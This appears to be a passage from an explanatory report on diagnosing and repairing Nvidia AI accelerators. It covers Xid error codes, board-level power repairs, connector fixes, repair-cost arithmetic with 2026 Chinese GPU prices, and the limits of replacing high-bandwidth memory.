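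An owner who skips these checks may pay for shipping and diagnosis, and wait weeks, for a module that works.

### Reading the error codes

Nvidia's driver writes numbered error reports, called Xid codes, to the system log. These codes narrow the search but rarely identify the fault. Xid 79, for instance, means the GPU has "fallen off the bus" and the server can no longer communicate with it. The cause could be a failed power circuit on the module, a faulty retimer, a bad connector or a dead die. Nvidia cautions in *XID Errors* that one code can have several causes and that corrupted memory could trigger almost any code.

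Official documents conflict on some codes. Nvidia's *GPU Node Triage* lists Xid 31 as a suspected hardware problem and refers the owner to the vendor. Huawei Cloud's *How Do I Handle Recoverable Xid Errors?* calls it a non-hardware fault, possibly caused by a program using an invalid memory address, and Nvidia's older guide also attributes it to the program. The owner can settle the question by running other programs on the same GPU, or by running the suspect program under a memory checker, which Nvidia's *Working with Xid Errors* recommends for suspected programming errors.

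The memory codes are easier to follow. A GPU corrects single-bit errors itself, and Xid 92 means it is doing so unusually often. Xid 48 means two bits were wrong at once, which the GPU can detect but not correct. The A100 and later models then assign a spare row of memory, log this as Xid 63 and make the change at the next reset. Xid 64 means the GPU could not record the replacement. According to the handbook *ML Engineering*, if Xid 64 returns for the same address after a restart, the replacement has failed and the GPU needs exchanging. For an independent repairer, this means the fault is inside the sealed package.

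One fault can fill a log with repeated messages, so the number of errors is a poor guide to the number of faults. Cui, Ranjan and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems*, analyzed 855 days of logs from Delta, a University of Illinois system with 1,168 Nvidia GPUs. To account for repeats, they merged identical messages from the same GPU within five seconds of each other. One memory error lasted 17 days because nobody noticed that the GPU needed a reset.

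Delta's GPU memory was more than 30 times as reliable as the other GPU hardware, measured by average time between errors. Cui and colleagues counted errors rather than permanent failures, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the operators' data that Patel and colleagues cite, in which HBM is the leading cause of GPU failures. A restart clears many errors in the other hardware, such as a hang in the GPU's control processor, but a memory bank that has run out of spare rows stays broken.

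An owner who misreads the codes may retire a working GPU after mistaking a recoverable error for a permanent failure, or pay for board repairs that cannot fix failing memory.

Nvidia calls its Field Diagnostic the authoritative test of a GPU's health, but tells owners to ask their server vendor whether and how to run it. An independent repairer can more easily use DCGM, whose long test takes about 30 minutes. Even the Field Diagnostic can leave a problem unexplained. Dell's *PowerEdge* page on the R7515 server describes a T4, a smaller Nvidia card, that kept stopping with Xid 8 errors after a driver update but passed the diagnostic. The card was at 42°C, so it was not overheating. The software or the server may have caused the errors, or the diagnostic may have missed a fault that only the customer's program triggered.

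### Trying another slot

The repairer can now swap the suspect module with a working one. If the fault moves with the module, the module is bad, and if it stays with the slot, the problem is in the baseboard or server. Exxact recommends testing both the card and the slot, as does Nvidia in its return process. Swapping a PCIe card takes minutes, but swapping an SXM module can mean partly dismantling the server.

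Errors on NVLink, the direct connection between GPUs, are a good reason to do the test properly. Cui and colleagues attribute them to faulty GPUs, faulty connectors or poor installation. The driver reports them as Xid 74, followed by a string of hexadecimal numbers, and Nvidia explains how to read the bits of the first number. Bits 4 and 5 point to faulty hardware. Bits 21 and 22 point to a weak signal, for which Nvidia advises checking the mechanical connections. An owner who doesn't check which bits are set could send away a GPU that was only badly seated.

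During the exchange, a bent pin in the slot can damage the good module, and a module with a short circuit can damage a good baseboard. It is therefore sensible to inspect the connectors and check the module's power input for a short beforehand. Faults can also be intermittent. The missing GPUs in Dell's server may return after a power cycle, so one successful start in a new slot proves little, and the module should also pass a long test under load.

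### Inspecting and measuring the board

Nvidia's public instructions end here because the official next step is to return the module. An independent repairer instead removes the heat sink and continues with ordinary electronics practice.

Under a microscope, the repairer looks for burned components, cracked capacitors, corroded pins, leaked coolant and signs of earlier repairs. A burn mark shows where too much current flowed but doesn't show the cause. A power stage can burn because it failed or because the part it supplied had shorted, and if the part had shorted, a new power stage may burn too. If the die is visibly cracked, the repairer abandons the repair and keeps the unit for spare parts.

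With the power off, the repairer then measures the resistance between each supply line and ground. A reading near zero on the 12 V or 48 V input usually means that a power stage or capacitor has shorted. The line that feeds the processor is harder to judge, because a large, healthy die can measure less than an ohm. A technician who mistakes this for a short may write off a good GPU. The best reference is a reading from the same point on a working module of the same model, so a workshop that handles many H100s has an advantage.

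If the processor's line measures much lower than the reference, the short may be in a power stage or in the die. To find out which, the repairer can feed the line a low voltage with a limited current and watch with a thermal camera for the part that warms up. A workshop can replace a power stage but not a die. Sometimes both have failed, because a shorted power stage can pass the full input voltage to a processor built for about 1 volt, so the GPU may still be dead after the repairer fixes the board.

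If there is no short, the repairer switches on the power and checks which voltages appear. The supplies start in a fixed order, so the first missing voltage shows where to look. The cause may be a fuse, a power stage, the chip that controls it or a missing start signal. If all the voltages are present but the server does not detect the GPU, possible causes include the firmware chip, the die and the solder joints under the package. If the repairer skips the resistance test, powering a shorted board can burn parts that had survived. A probe that slips and bridges two contacts can do the same.

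X-ray images show the solder joints hidden under the package. Missing balls, merged balls and large voids are fairly easy to see, but a hairline crack may need an angled view or a three-dimensional scan, so a clean image does not rule out a bad joint. X-rays do not show whether the transistors work. They are also poor at finding layers that have separated inside the package, for which manufacturers use ultrasound. A technician who wrongly blames the joints will heat an expensive package needlessly and may damage it.

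### Which faults a workshop can repair

Anton Shilov, who analyzed the Reuters report for Tom's Hardware, expects constant heavy use to dry out thermal paste, wear board components, damage connector pins and, in some cards, cause fan trouble. The harder cases are probably failed power circuits, cracked solder joints and degraded HBM. Shilov considers a cracked die or an interposer that is separating unrepairable but relatively rare. These are a hardware journalist's inferences, not a count of failed units. The table combines them with Nvidia's error codes and the measurements above.

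| Symptom | Likely part | Can a workshop repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Xid 13 or 31 in one program only | The program | Nothing to repair |
| Thermal violation and reduced clock speed | Fan, airflow or thermal paste | Yes, cheaply |
| Xid 74 with the weak-signal bits | Connector or poor seating | Usually |
| Xid 79, GPU missing | Retimer, connector, power circuit, solder joint or die | Depends on the part, so the full sequence is necessary |
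| Xid 48 followed by Xid 63 | One row of memory | No need, because the GPU uses a spare row after a reset |
| Xid 64 or 95 that returns after restarts | HBM | Not without opening the package |
| Power input shorted to ground | Power stage or capacitor | Yes, if the die survived |
| One voltage missing, no short | Fuse, control chip or power stage | Usually |
| All voltages present, GPU not detected | Firmware chip, solder joint or die | Sometimes, but not if the die has failed |
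| Cracked die or separated layers | Die or interposer | No, but the unit can serve as a donor |

Neither Shilov nor the Shenzhen firms say how common each fault is, so an owner cannot use the table to estimate the overall chance of success. Diagnosis gives a better estimate for a particular unit.

### When a repair is worth trying

The decision to repair also depends on the value of the dead unit's parts. Let *p* be the chance of success, *V* the value of the repaired unit and *C* the cost of the repair. The dead unit is worth *S* as scrap now and *S′* after a failed attempt. The owner should repair it if

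*pV* + (1 − *p*)*S′* − *C* > *S*

The repair breaks even when *p* = (*S* + *C* − *S′*) / (*V* − *S′*). Suppose *V* = $25,000, *C* = $5,000, *S* = $3,000 and *S′* = $2,000. The break-even chance of success is then $6,000 / $23,000, or about 0.26. At a 50% chance of success, the repair is worth $8,500 on average, against $3,000 for selling the unit as scrap. If the repair charge is $2,000, which is within the Shenzhen range, the break-even chance drops to 0.13.

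If buyers expect a repaired unit to last only half as long and so pay $12,500 for it, the break-even chance of a successful repair in the $5,000 example rises to 0.57.

Diagnosis is valuable because it shows which modules are worth trying to repair. Suppose half of an owner's dead modules have board faults with a 70 percent chance of repair, and the other half have package faults with a 5 percent chance. The average chance is 37.5 percent, so without a diagnosis the owner should send them all in, for an average value of $5,625 per module. With a reliable diagnosis, the owner can send in only the modules with board faults and scrap the rest, which raises the average to $8,050. The diagnosis would therefore be worth up to $2,425 per module, about seven times the $350 that Ensei charges.

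If the workshop charges only for a successful repair, the owner compares *p*(*V* − *C*) + (1 − *p*)*S′* with *S*, and the break-even chance of success falls from 26 to about 6 percent. A $350 diagnosis fee after a failure, as in Ensei's offer, raises it to about 7 percent. The owner still risks losing parts that a failed attempt would ruin.

Workshops will probably charge more on these terms. One that succeeds half the time must charge $10,000 per success to earn the same as it would from $5,000 per attempt, and the owner pays the same on average either way. But the workshop bears most of the risk, which gives it a reason to refuse difficult modules and to define success loosely, for example as a GPU that starts. The owner should therefore agree on a test under load before paying.

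### Chinese prices in 2026

Scarcity raises *V*. James reported that A100 server prices had tripled, which took the price per GPU, including its share of the server, from about 25,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 75,000 in June. Suppose a repair costs 15,000 yuan and scrap is worth the same share of *V* as in the first example, 12 percent before a failed attempt and 8 percent after it. The break-even chance of success then falls from 70 to 26 percent.

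The price of the B300 has risen even faster. A server with eight B300s cost about 4 million yuan (roughly $560,000) in late 2025 and about $1 million by the end of April 2026, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidias B300 server at US1 million in China*. By June it cost more than 8 million yuan, or over $1.1 million, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Trade wars*, which cited the Financial Times. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gave a black-market price of $2.8 million on November 9, a week before the United States announced its rule on remote access.

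The rule then triggered a sell-off. Stan (2026), in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale*, reported that sellers were offering thousands of B300s meant for data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. The sell-off does not seem to have lowered prices inside China. The $3.4 million price that Ferreira reported dates from after the rule. In early December, 方 (2026), in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*, cited a price of $3 million from the South China Morning Post. The lower figure is weak evidence that prices fell, because these are asking prices and a Shenzhen reseller said that B300 servers were out of stock.

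The price of renting a B300 in China rose almost 10 percent after mid-November, while the American price fell about 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19, according to 方. The surplus is outside China, and tighter controls make it harder to bring in. Chinese buyers who cannot find a B300 are turning to the H200, H100 and even the A100. Their demand probably supports the prices of these older models, which the Shenzhen workshops already repair.

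At $3 million per server, each B300 is worth $375,000. If scrap again fetches 12 percent of that before a failed attempt and 8 percent after it, an $8,000 repair breaks even at a 7 percent chance of success. The simpler calculation based on price alone gave 2 percent. The break-even chance is higher here because a failed attempt ruins $15,000 worth of parts, nearly twice the repair fee. If it ruined all the parts, the break-even chance would be 14 percent. An owner of a dead B300 should therefore care more about a workshop's skill than its price.

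The owner can also store the dead B300 until workshops have more experience with Blackwell, but its value may fall in the meantime. 方 reported that President Trump has said the United States might allow Blackwell sales to China in two to three years, once a newer generation is out. Owners of A100s have less to gain by waiting, since workshops already know the hardware and it has fewer useful years left.

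## Repairing the circuit board

Power circuits cover most of an accelerator's board, so a technician who has traced a fault to the board will usually be repairing them. That requires knowing how the board converts 12 or 48 volts to the voltages the GPU package uses, and the order in which those voltages start.

### How the board feeds the processor

In *Energizing AI*, Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) calculate that a 700-watt GPU running at 0.8 volts draws 875 amperes. At 12 volts, the same power takes only about 60 amperes. The heat lost in a conductor grows with the square of the current, so the board carries power at the higher voltage and converts it right next to the GPU package. Servers have been moving from 12 to 48 volts for the same reason, since quartering the current cuts the loss to a sixteenth. PCIe cards generally still take 12 volts, while SXM modules take about 48 and usually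 lower it in two steps. In a design from the power-chip maker Monolithic Power Systems (2023), the first step lowers it to between 5 and 12 volts and the second to the processor's voltage.

Power stages do the last step of the voltage conversion. Each contains two transistors and a driver that switches them. The upper transistor connects the supply to an inductor, the lower one connects the inductor to ground, and they alternate hundreds of thousands of times a second. The inductor and a bank of capacitors smooth the pulses into a steady voltage, roughly equal to the input voltage times the fraction of time the upper transistor is on. Converting 12 volts to 0.8 requires the upper transistor to be on one-fifteenth of the time, or about 133 nanoseconds per cycle at 500,000 cycles a second.

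No single power stage can carry 875 amperes. The limit for one server part is 70 amperes, according to onsemi's *FDMF3170 Smart Power Stage (SPS) Modules with Integrated Current and Temperature Monitors* (2016). Boards therefore divide the current among many parallel circuits, called phases, and a controller chip switches them in turn.

When the GPU is nearly idle, the controller turns most of the phases off. On Nvidia's Pascal gaming cards, which date from 2016, only one or two phases run at idle, according to Repair Wiki's *Nvidia Pascal (GTX 1000) GPU Diagnosing Guide*. A board with a bad stage may therefore start normally and crash when a program needs more power. Ensei also lists intermittent crashes as a usual sign of a failed power circuit.

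The board makes several other voltages. niconiconi's *All GB/s without FLOPS*, which includes a repair log for a board nearly identical to the A100's, describes that board's voltages. The PCIe slot supplies 3.3 and 12 volts, and an external plug supplies two more 12-volt lines. The external lines feed the processor, at about 1 volt, and the main memory supply. The slot's 12 volts become 5, 2.5 and 1.35 volts and a separate supply for the PCIe signals, while its 3.3 volts become 1.8 volts for the control circuits.

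### Why the voltages start in order

These supplies cannot all start at once. If one part of a chip has power and another does not, the chip may start in an invalid state, or current may flow backward into the unpowered part and damage it. Most of the converters therefore have an enable input and a power-good output. A converter starts when its enable input receives a signal. Once its voltage is correct, its power-good output enables the next converter.

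In the A100 design, the sequence begins when 12 volts reach the board. Two resistors divide this down to 2.5 volts, which enables the 5-volt converter. The 5-volt power-good signal then enables a 3.3-volt regulator and also goes to a set of logic gates, which control the 1.8-volt, 1.35-volt and PCIe supplies. The Pascal cards follow a similar order: 5 volts, 1.8 volts, the processor, then the memory and PCIe supplies.

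If one voltage is missing, everything that powers up after it stays off. The 5-volt converter and the 3.3-volt regulator are small chips that usually cost about a dollar, but a fault in either can keep a $10,000 GPU from starting. The server then reports the GPU as missing, as it would if the die had failed. A defective small part can also disable GPUs across a whole fleet, as faulty resistors did in the Titan supercomputer.

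A missing voltage can make good power stages look bad. The onsemi part needs four inputs before it will switch: the 12-volt supply, 5 volts for its driver, an enable signal and the controller's pulses. If a whole row of stages is inactive, the technician should check these inputs before replacing any stages.

### A repair on the A100's board

Niconiconi repaired a CMP 170HX, a card Nvidia released in 2021 for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. These cards once cost $5,000 and later sold second-hand in China for $400 to $500. The CMP 170HX has the same GA100 chip as the A100, but with much of its performance locked. Its circuit board matches that of the 40 GB PCIe A100 down to the numbering of the components, except that Nvidia left out some power phases and the parts for NVLink. The 80 GB and SXM versions of the A100 have different boards.

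niconiconi had bought the card to develop simulation software and had just fitted a water-cooling block. The card ran for about an hour and then vanished from the PCIe bus. The cause may have been wear from mining or a mistake during the installation, such as a thermal pad too short to keep the metal block off an empty chip position.

niconiconi first measured the resistance between each 12-volt input and ground. It was high, so none of the inputs had shorted. With the power on, the inductors beside the GPU showed no voltage or switching. The phases were unlikely to have all failed at once, so niconiconi suspected that an earlier voltage was missing.

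An oscilloscope showed that the 5-volt converter was repeatedly starting and stopping, producing pulses that lasted dozens of nanoseconds and were dozens of microseconds apart. Either the converter was faulty or a short was triggering its protective shutdown. niconiconi removed the chip with hot air and fed the 5-volt line from a bench power supply. The line did not draw too much current, so it had no short. But the contact for the power-good signal measured only 5 ohms to ground, so one of the chips receiving that signal had probably shorted.

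The schematics showed which chips those were. Most were identical logic gates, and testing them would have meant removing them one by one. The 3.3-volt regulator was easier to test because it received the signal through a zero-ohm resistor, which serves as a removable link. When niconiconi pushed the resistor off with a soldering iron, the short disappeared, so the regulator was probably the cause.

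A new converter restored the 5-volt supply. The old one may not have been faulty, since the short on its power-good line could have stopped it.

Replacing the 3.3-volt regulator was riskier. Its contacts are underneath, where a beginner can easily leave one badly soldered. If the bad joint is on the feedback contact, the regulator raises its output to 5 volts and can destroy most of the 3.3-volt logic on the board. niconiconi therefore tested it with a temporary resistor that set its output to 1.8 volts, and fed it 3.3 volts instead of 5 so a bad joint could not put more than 3.3 volts on the line. The regulator produced nothing until niconiconi connected its enable input to 3.3 volts by hand, after which it output the correct 1.8 volts.

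The 3.3-volt supply still did not start with the original resistor back in place. Under a microscope, niconiconi saw a copper trace running directly between the two pads of the removed link, so removing the link should have had no effect. The short had disappeared because the repair work had broken a connection elsewhere on the board. This cut off the regulator's side of the line, where the short was, so the diagnosis was still correct. niconiconi ran a thin enameled wire from a nearby logic chip to the regulator to carry the power-good signal. The remaining voltages came up and the computer detected the GPU.

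Heat may have caused the break. A modern graphics board often has 8 to 12 layers, and the copper in them conducts heat away from the part being removed. niconiconi had to apply hot air at 420°C to the area for two minutes before any chip would come off. Heating the board this much can lift its pads and traces. A heater under the board reduces the risk because the hot air then has to supply less of the heat.

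niconiconi used leaked schematics of the A100 and called the repair "otherwise impossible". Without them, the 5-ohm reading would have been of little use, because nothing on the board shows which chips share the line. A workshop with a second board could find out by probing from contact to contact, so for a well-equipped workshop "impossible" may be too strong. But that would take much longer, and some connections run through inner layers.

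niconiconi designs circuit boards but had never diagnosed a graphics card before this repair, and learned the method from repair videos and Repair Wiki's guide. The card had failed after an hour of use, so most of the benchmarks niconiconi published, including a half-hour run at 180 watts, were probably run after the repair.

### Shorted power stages

A failed 3.3-volt regulator usually leaves the GPU unharmed, but a shorted power stage can destroy it, because only the stage's upper transistor separates the GPU from the 12-volt supply.

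Protection inside the power stage may not prevent this. When onsemi's part detects a shorted upper transistor, it raises a fault signal but continues to follow the controller's commands. A similar part from Renesas can disable the controller, but that does not open a transistor that has melted into a short. Something upstream, such as a fuse or the server's power supply, has to cut the current, and it may act too late.

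Northwest Repair, a workshop that films its work for YouTube, found this kind of damage in an RTX 4090 gaming card. According to 3DTested's *GPU surgeon attempts to rescue fatally-bent RTX 4090*, the 12-volt, 1.8-volt and memory supplies had all shorted, but the processor's resistance looked normal. The technician fed 5 amperes into the board and saw one power stage light up on the thermal camera. Replacing it with one from a donor board cleared every short except the one in the memory supply. When the technician fed current into that supply, the processor heated up, which showed that it had been dead from the start despite its normal resistance reading.

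A simple check might have given an earlier warning in a case like this. Repair Wiki's *Short on 12V or 3.3V rail on Pascal (GTX 1000) GPUs Repair* recommends feeding 1 volt at up to 10 amperes into a shorted 12-volt line while measuring the voltage at the GPU. If the reading is above 0.1 volts, a transistor is probably passing the input to the GPU. The technician then moves the bench supply's ground lead to the GPU's supply line. Current flows through the shorted transistor and back to the bench supply without crossing the GPU, and the heat reveals which transistor has failed. The same check on the memory supply would show whether the 12-volt line had reached the memory.

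The injected voltage has to be low. Tom's Hardware's *Dead RTX 4090 gets cooked beyond salvation* describes an owner who injected 21 volts and 21 amperes into a modified 48 GB RTX 4090 before sending it to Northwest Repair. The technician found a shorted transistor in the memory supply, several dead memory chips and hot spots in the processor, and gave up. The technician concluded that the transistor had put 12 volts into the memory, which is plausible, but the owner's 21 volts could have done some of the damage.

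If the processor has survived, replacing the stage is ordinary hot-air work. The technician removes the shorted part, checks that the short is gone and solders in a new part. If the new part shorts immediately, Repair Wiki advises replacing the chip that drives it as well.

The new stage should be the same model as the old one. Stages from different makers may fit the same pads but still not work together. The onsemi part reports its current to the controller at 5 microamperes per ampere and its temperature at 8 millivolts per degree. A substitute with a different scale would give the controller false readings, which might cause it to shut down a healthy board or overload some of the phases.

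In a 48-volt module, the first voltage converter could also cause damage. The onsemi stage can withstand a sustained input of at most 25 volts. If a module uses similar stages and its first converter fails in a way that lets 48 volts through, the failure could destroy many stages at once, and possibly the processor. The risk depends on the converter's design, since some types have no direct path from input to output.

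Power stages on newer boards may also be harder to replace. Today's boards place them around the processor, but Electronic Design's *Multiphase Power Module Supplies AI from Beneath the Board* describes modules that sit on the underside, directly below the processor, which shortens the path of the current. A technician replacing such a module would have to heat the board right under the GPU package, which could disturb the package's solder joints.

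### Capacitors

Capacitors are easier to replace than power stages, but a failed one can leave a unit just as unresponsive. A ceramic capacitor may crack when the board bends and short the supply to ground. Technicians find it the same way they find a shorted power stage. After removing it, they check the resistance again, because a second part may have shorted too.

A replacement capacitor must match the original in capacitance, size, voltage rating and type of ceramic. Ceramic capacitors usually carry no markings, so a technician needs the schematics or the same capacitor from a working board to learn the value. onsemi recommends placing the input capacitors right next to the power stage's pins because longer connections cause voltage spikes when the transistors switch. A board may run for a while with one of many parallel capacitors missing, but the neighboring parts will be under more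 strain.

Other capacitors sit on the PCIe lanes, where they pass data signals and block steady voltage. A lane without them does not work. Nvidia left them out on 12 of the CMP 170HX's 16 lanes, so the card reports a 16-lane link but uses only four. An A100 that has lost some of these capacitors in handling may behave the same way. It would still calculate at full speed but exchange data with the server more slowly, and an owner who overlooks the reported link width could blame software for the slowdown.

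### Connectors

Northwest Repair also worked on an H200 NVL, the PCIe version of the H200, which sells for about $30,000. The card did not switch on. 3DTested's *Troublesome 16-pin connector sidelines $30,000 H200 Hopper GPU* reports that most of the pins in its power connector were bent or damaged, probably because someone had forced the plug in.

The connector has large pins for power and four small sense pins, through which the card detects what the cable can supply. The technician took sense pins from a spare connector, cut them to shape and soldered them in, but in the wrong order. The technician rearranged the wires in the plug to match instead of removing the pins. A short in the board's sense circuit still kept the card from switching on. The technician then disconnected a resistor that linked the sense pins to the rest of the card, and the card received power.

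This repair restored power but disabled a safety check. According to the encyclopedia article *12VHPWR*, the connector can carry up to 600 watts, and since a 2023 revision the sense pins make contact only if the power pins are fully seated. The change is meant to keep partly seated plugs from melting. With the sense circuit disconnected, the H200 may start with a loose plug or a cable that is too weak. A workshop that uses this bypass should tell the owner, who can then check the cable and secure the plug.

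The technician returned the card without testing it under load, saying that an H200 does not run on a desktop motherboard, but an H200 NVL should run on one with a suitable slot, enough power and a strong fan. The customer later confirmed that the card worked, but did not pay. This is a real repair of a data-center GPU, but the customer's report is the only evidence that it succeeded.

An unsuitable cable can cause the same symptom in an undamaged card. A customer of the server maker Supermicro replaced H100s with H200 NVLs, and the new cards did not switch on or appear in the system. The old cables supported only 450 watts, so Supermicro recommended 600-watt cables, which cost far less than sending undamaged GPUs for repair.

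Standard power connectors are easy to buy, but others are not. The RTX 5090 Founders Edition, a gaming card, has its PCIe contacts on a separate small board, and a repairer could not find the connector between the two boards for sale, according to Tom's Hardware's *‘Never in your life buy a 5090 Founders Edition’* (2025). The professional RTX PRO 6000 has a similar design. One of these $10,000 cards became unusable when its connector board snapped and no replacement was available, though the rest of the card may still have worked (Wccftech, *$10,000 RTX PRO 6000 Becomes Useless*, 2025).

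Nvidia keeps even the wiring of its SXM connectors confidential. bbenchoff's *Reverse Engineering the Nvidia SXM2 Socket* (2025) notes that the pin assignments and mechanical drawings of the old SXM2 form were still under nondisclosure agreements in mid-2025. bbenchoff worked out the pins from a simple adapter board sold in China. Workshops could presumably do the same for the H100's SXM5 form, though it has more connections to trace. Ensei advertises repairs of bent pins, cracked housings and lifted pads on these connectors. Straightening a pin takes only a microscope and a steady hand, but replacing a whole connector requires a part from a donor unit or an unofficial supplier.

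When a connector burns, other parts of the card may be damaged too. On another RTX 4090, Northwest Repair replaced burned PCIe contacts with ones cut from a donor board, attaching them with epoxy and connecting them with copper wire. The technician showed that the card drew power from the slot but not that it ran under load (Tom's Hardware's *Burned RTX 4090 brought back from the dead*). TweakTown's *Vietnamese repair shop received an RTX 5090* describes worse damage, with the fire burning down to the board's copper layers and destroying both the GPU and its memory. Replacing the connector would not have fixed that card.

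### Cracked joints and broken traces

Repeated heating and cooling or bending the board can crack the solder joints under a part. If the part is a small chip, the technician can add flux and remelt the solder, or remove the chip and reattach it with fresh solder. Repairing cracked joints under the GPU package is a much bigger job because the package has to come off.

A crack in the board breaks the copper traces, some of which run through inner layers where no tool can reach them. Repairers usually run a wire from one end of the broken connection to the other. Tom's Hardware's *Dead RTX 5090 with a cracked PCB gets urgent surgery* describes in detail one such repair by Northwest Repair, in which almost every step exposed or caused another fault.

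The card switched on but gave no picture. A memory test pointed to a fault in one chip, and the card started after the technician reballed it. Then the fans ran at full speed and the PCIe connection failed. The technician suspected the joints under the GPU and reballed that too, which left a short in the memory supply. The short came from the memory chip reballed earlier, and replacing that chip cleared it. The PCIe connection still didn't work, probably because the repeated heating had widened the crack in the board.

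Half of the power phases were not receiving the signal that switches on their drivers. The technician restored that signal with one wire and the missing PCIe enable signal with another. The card then started, but it failed again after reassembly. A third wire, carrying 3.3 volts to the enable input of a memory phase, fixed it, and the card passed a round of benchmarks and games.

All three wires in this repair carried an on-off signal, as did niconiconi's on the CMP 170HX. Such signals change slowly and need almost no current, so the path of the wire hardly matters. Repairers can also bridge a damaged power trace with wire, as one did on an RTX 5090 whose owner had botched a modification (Club386's *How to destroy a £4,999 MSI RTX 5090 Lightning Z*). But a thin wire cannot replace the copper sheets that carry hundreds of amperes to the processor. Loose wires are also poorly suited to PCIe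 and NVLink signals, which change billions of times a second and depend on paired traces of matching length and spacing.

An accelerator with a broken data lane may still be usable. The CMP 170HX works with four of its 16 PCIe lanes, so an A100 with damage to the higher-numbered lanes may also work over a narrower link, which could be acceptable for jobs that fit on one GPU. The first lane has to work, however. According to Repair Wiki, miners who plugged in an extension card backward could burn out that lane inside the processor, and the computer may then not detect the card at all.

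Tom's Hardware also blamed buried traces for the failure of the 48 GB RTX 4090, but only in the headline. The article's measurements point to the shorted transistor and the damage it did to the memory and processor. The article suggests that repeated heating had warped the board, which would have made a repair even harder. If only the board had been ruined, a technician could have moved the chips to another one, as the Zhengzhou workshop does with this model, but several memory chips and probably the processor had failed too.

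These gaming-card repairs show which techniques exist, but not how often they work on accelerators. Tom's Hardware says it usually covers only successful repairs, and a repairer with a YouTube channel has reason to film unusual jobs.

### Parts, documents and tools

Many parts on an accelerator's board are ordinary electronics, but a workshop cannot replace all of them with parts from a catalog. The multi-phase controller is the best example. *MP2888A Digital, Multi-Phase PWM Controller with PMBus and PWM-VID* (Monolithic Power Systems, 2018), the datasheet for a GPU power controller, describes a chip that stores its settings in its own memory, including the number of phases, the switching frequency and the shutdown limits. Customers order the chip under a configuration code arranged with the maker, and a password can lock the settings.

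A new controller with the wrong settings could therefore keep the board from starting or, worse, supply the wrong voltage. The safest replacement is a controller from a donor unit with the same board, since it already has the right settings. Otherwise the workshop has to copy the settings from a working board, if the lock allows it. Newer controllers also store their configuration on the chip, including the MP2890, which is presented in the distributor Alcom Electronics' *MP2890 Dual-Loop, Digital, 20-Phase Controller with PWM-VID Interface* (2026).

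The stored data can also help with diagnosis. The MP2888A records the type of fault when it shuts down, including faults in the power stages. A workshop that can read this record through the chip's data connection may learn which kind of failure came first. The maker sells a USB adapter for this connection.

| Part | Where a workshop can get it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Resistors, capacitors and fuses | Any electronics supplier | Finding the right value |
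| Logic gates and small converters | Electronics suppliers | Identifying the chip from its markings |
| 3.3-volt regulator in the A100 design | Parts traders | The full datasheet is confidential |
| Power stages | Electronics suppliers or donor units | The signals must suit the controller |
| Multi-phase controller | Donor units | The stored settings |
| 16-pin power connector | Electronics suppliers | Heavy copper makes soldering slow |
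| SXM and internal PCIe connectors | Donor units or unofficial suppliers | No official spare parts |
| Complete circuit board | Donor units | It must be the same version |

A workshop should identify parts from the board it is repairing. Patel and colleagues write that the whole A100 line used Vicor power parts, but the board that niconiconi repaired, which matches the 40 GB PCIe A100, has controllers from Monolithic Power Systems. The Vicor parts may be limited to the SXM modules. A workshop that bought spares based on Patel and colleagues' article would have the wrong ones for at least one version.

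The most useful documents are the schematics, which show how the components connect, and the board-layout file, which shows where each one is. The repair-forum guide *Graphics card repair basic measurements* treats the layout file as a necessity. Nvidia does not give either to independent repairers. Its public DGX H100/H200 Service Manual covers only replacing whole parts, so it does not help with repairing a dead 5-volt converter. According to niconiconi, schematics for computer boards routinely leak or reach repairers through gray markets, but it was a surprise to see them leak for a $10,000 server GPU.

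Whether a workshop can get the documents it needs therefore depends on luck. The leaked A100 schematics cover one version of one model, and a workshop that wants to repair H100 modules needs different ones. Without them, it can build its own records by measuring the resistance and voltage at many points on working modules and noting the order in which the power supplies start. Even then, it will have trouble with faults that depend on hidden connections, like the one on niconiconi's card.

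The basic tools are much easier to get. Repair Wiki lists a multimeter, a soldering iron, a soldering station and a thermal camera to find and replace a shorted part. niconiconi also needed a bench power supply, an oscilloscope, hot air and a microscope. For regular work on accelerator boards, a workshop should add a heater for the underside of the board and have access to an X-ray machine.

Repair also requires a way to power the unit on the bench. This is easy with a PCIe card, but an SXM module needs its baseboard or an adapter. One seller on the Chinese marketplace Goofish listed an adapter that connects an H100 SXM module to an ordinary PCIe slot and has points for measuring voltages (Wccftech's *SXM-To-PCIe Adapter Board Will Let Users Convert NVIDIA’s Top H100 AI GPUs*). A technician could use it to check the start sequence without risking a baseboard and the seven other modules on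 it. The adapter supplies about 525 watts, including power from the slot, so it cannot run a 700-watt H100 at full load.

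## Repairing or replacing high-bandwidth memory

Memory repair depends heavily on the hardware, though press reports on China's repair trade mention it as if it were one job. Workshops like the one in Zhengzhou routinely replace a gaming card's memory chips, which sit on the circuit board, but an H100's HBM is inside the GPU package. There appears to be no public teardown, X-ray image, video or customer report of an accelerator that went back to work with a new HBM stack. An owner with failing HBM therefore depends mostly on the repair features that Nvidia and the memory makers built into the hardware.

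### Graphics memory and HBM

Most gaming cards use GDDR memory. Each chip has its own package, with solder balls about 0.75 millimeters apart underneath. Even this memory has no socket. A reader commenting under Hackaday's *GPU RAM Upgrades Are Closer Than You Think* (2022) explains that the many data lines would make a socket hard to align and that connectors would degrade such fast signals.

HBM has far more joints in a smaller area. The figures below are for HBM2E, the generation in the 80 GB A100, and come mostly from Micron's 2021 technical brief *Integrating and Operating HBM2E Memory*. The H100 uses the newer HBM3, which has the same basic construction.

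| | GDDR6 chip | HBM2E stack |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Circuit board | Interposer inside the GPU package |
| Data lines | 32 | 1,024 |
| Solder joints | 180 | 6,303 |
| Spacing of the joints | About 750 micrometers | About 55 micrometers |
| Resin around the joints | Usually none | Underfill, often with molding beside the stack |

The HBM2E stack measures only 11 by 10 millimeters and has about 57 joints per square millimeter. If one joint in 10,000 fails during soldering, a GDDR6 chip will have no bad joints 98 percent of the time, but an HBM2E stack only 53 percent of the time. The practical difference is smaller because the stack has spare signal lines and only about a quarter of its joints carry signals. Most of the others supply power and ground in parallel, so losing one of them matters little.

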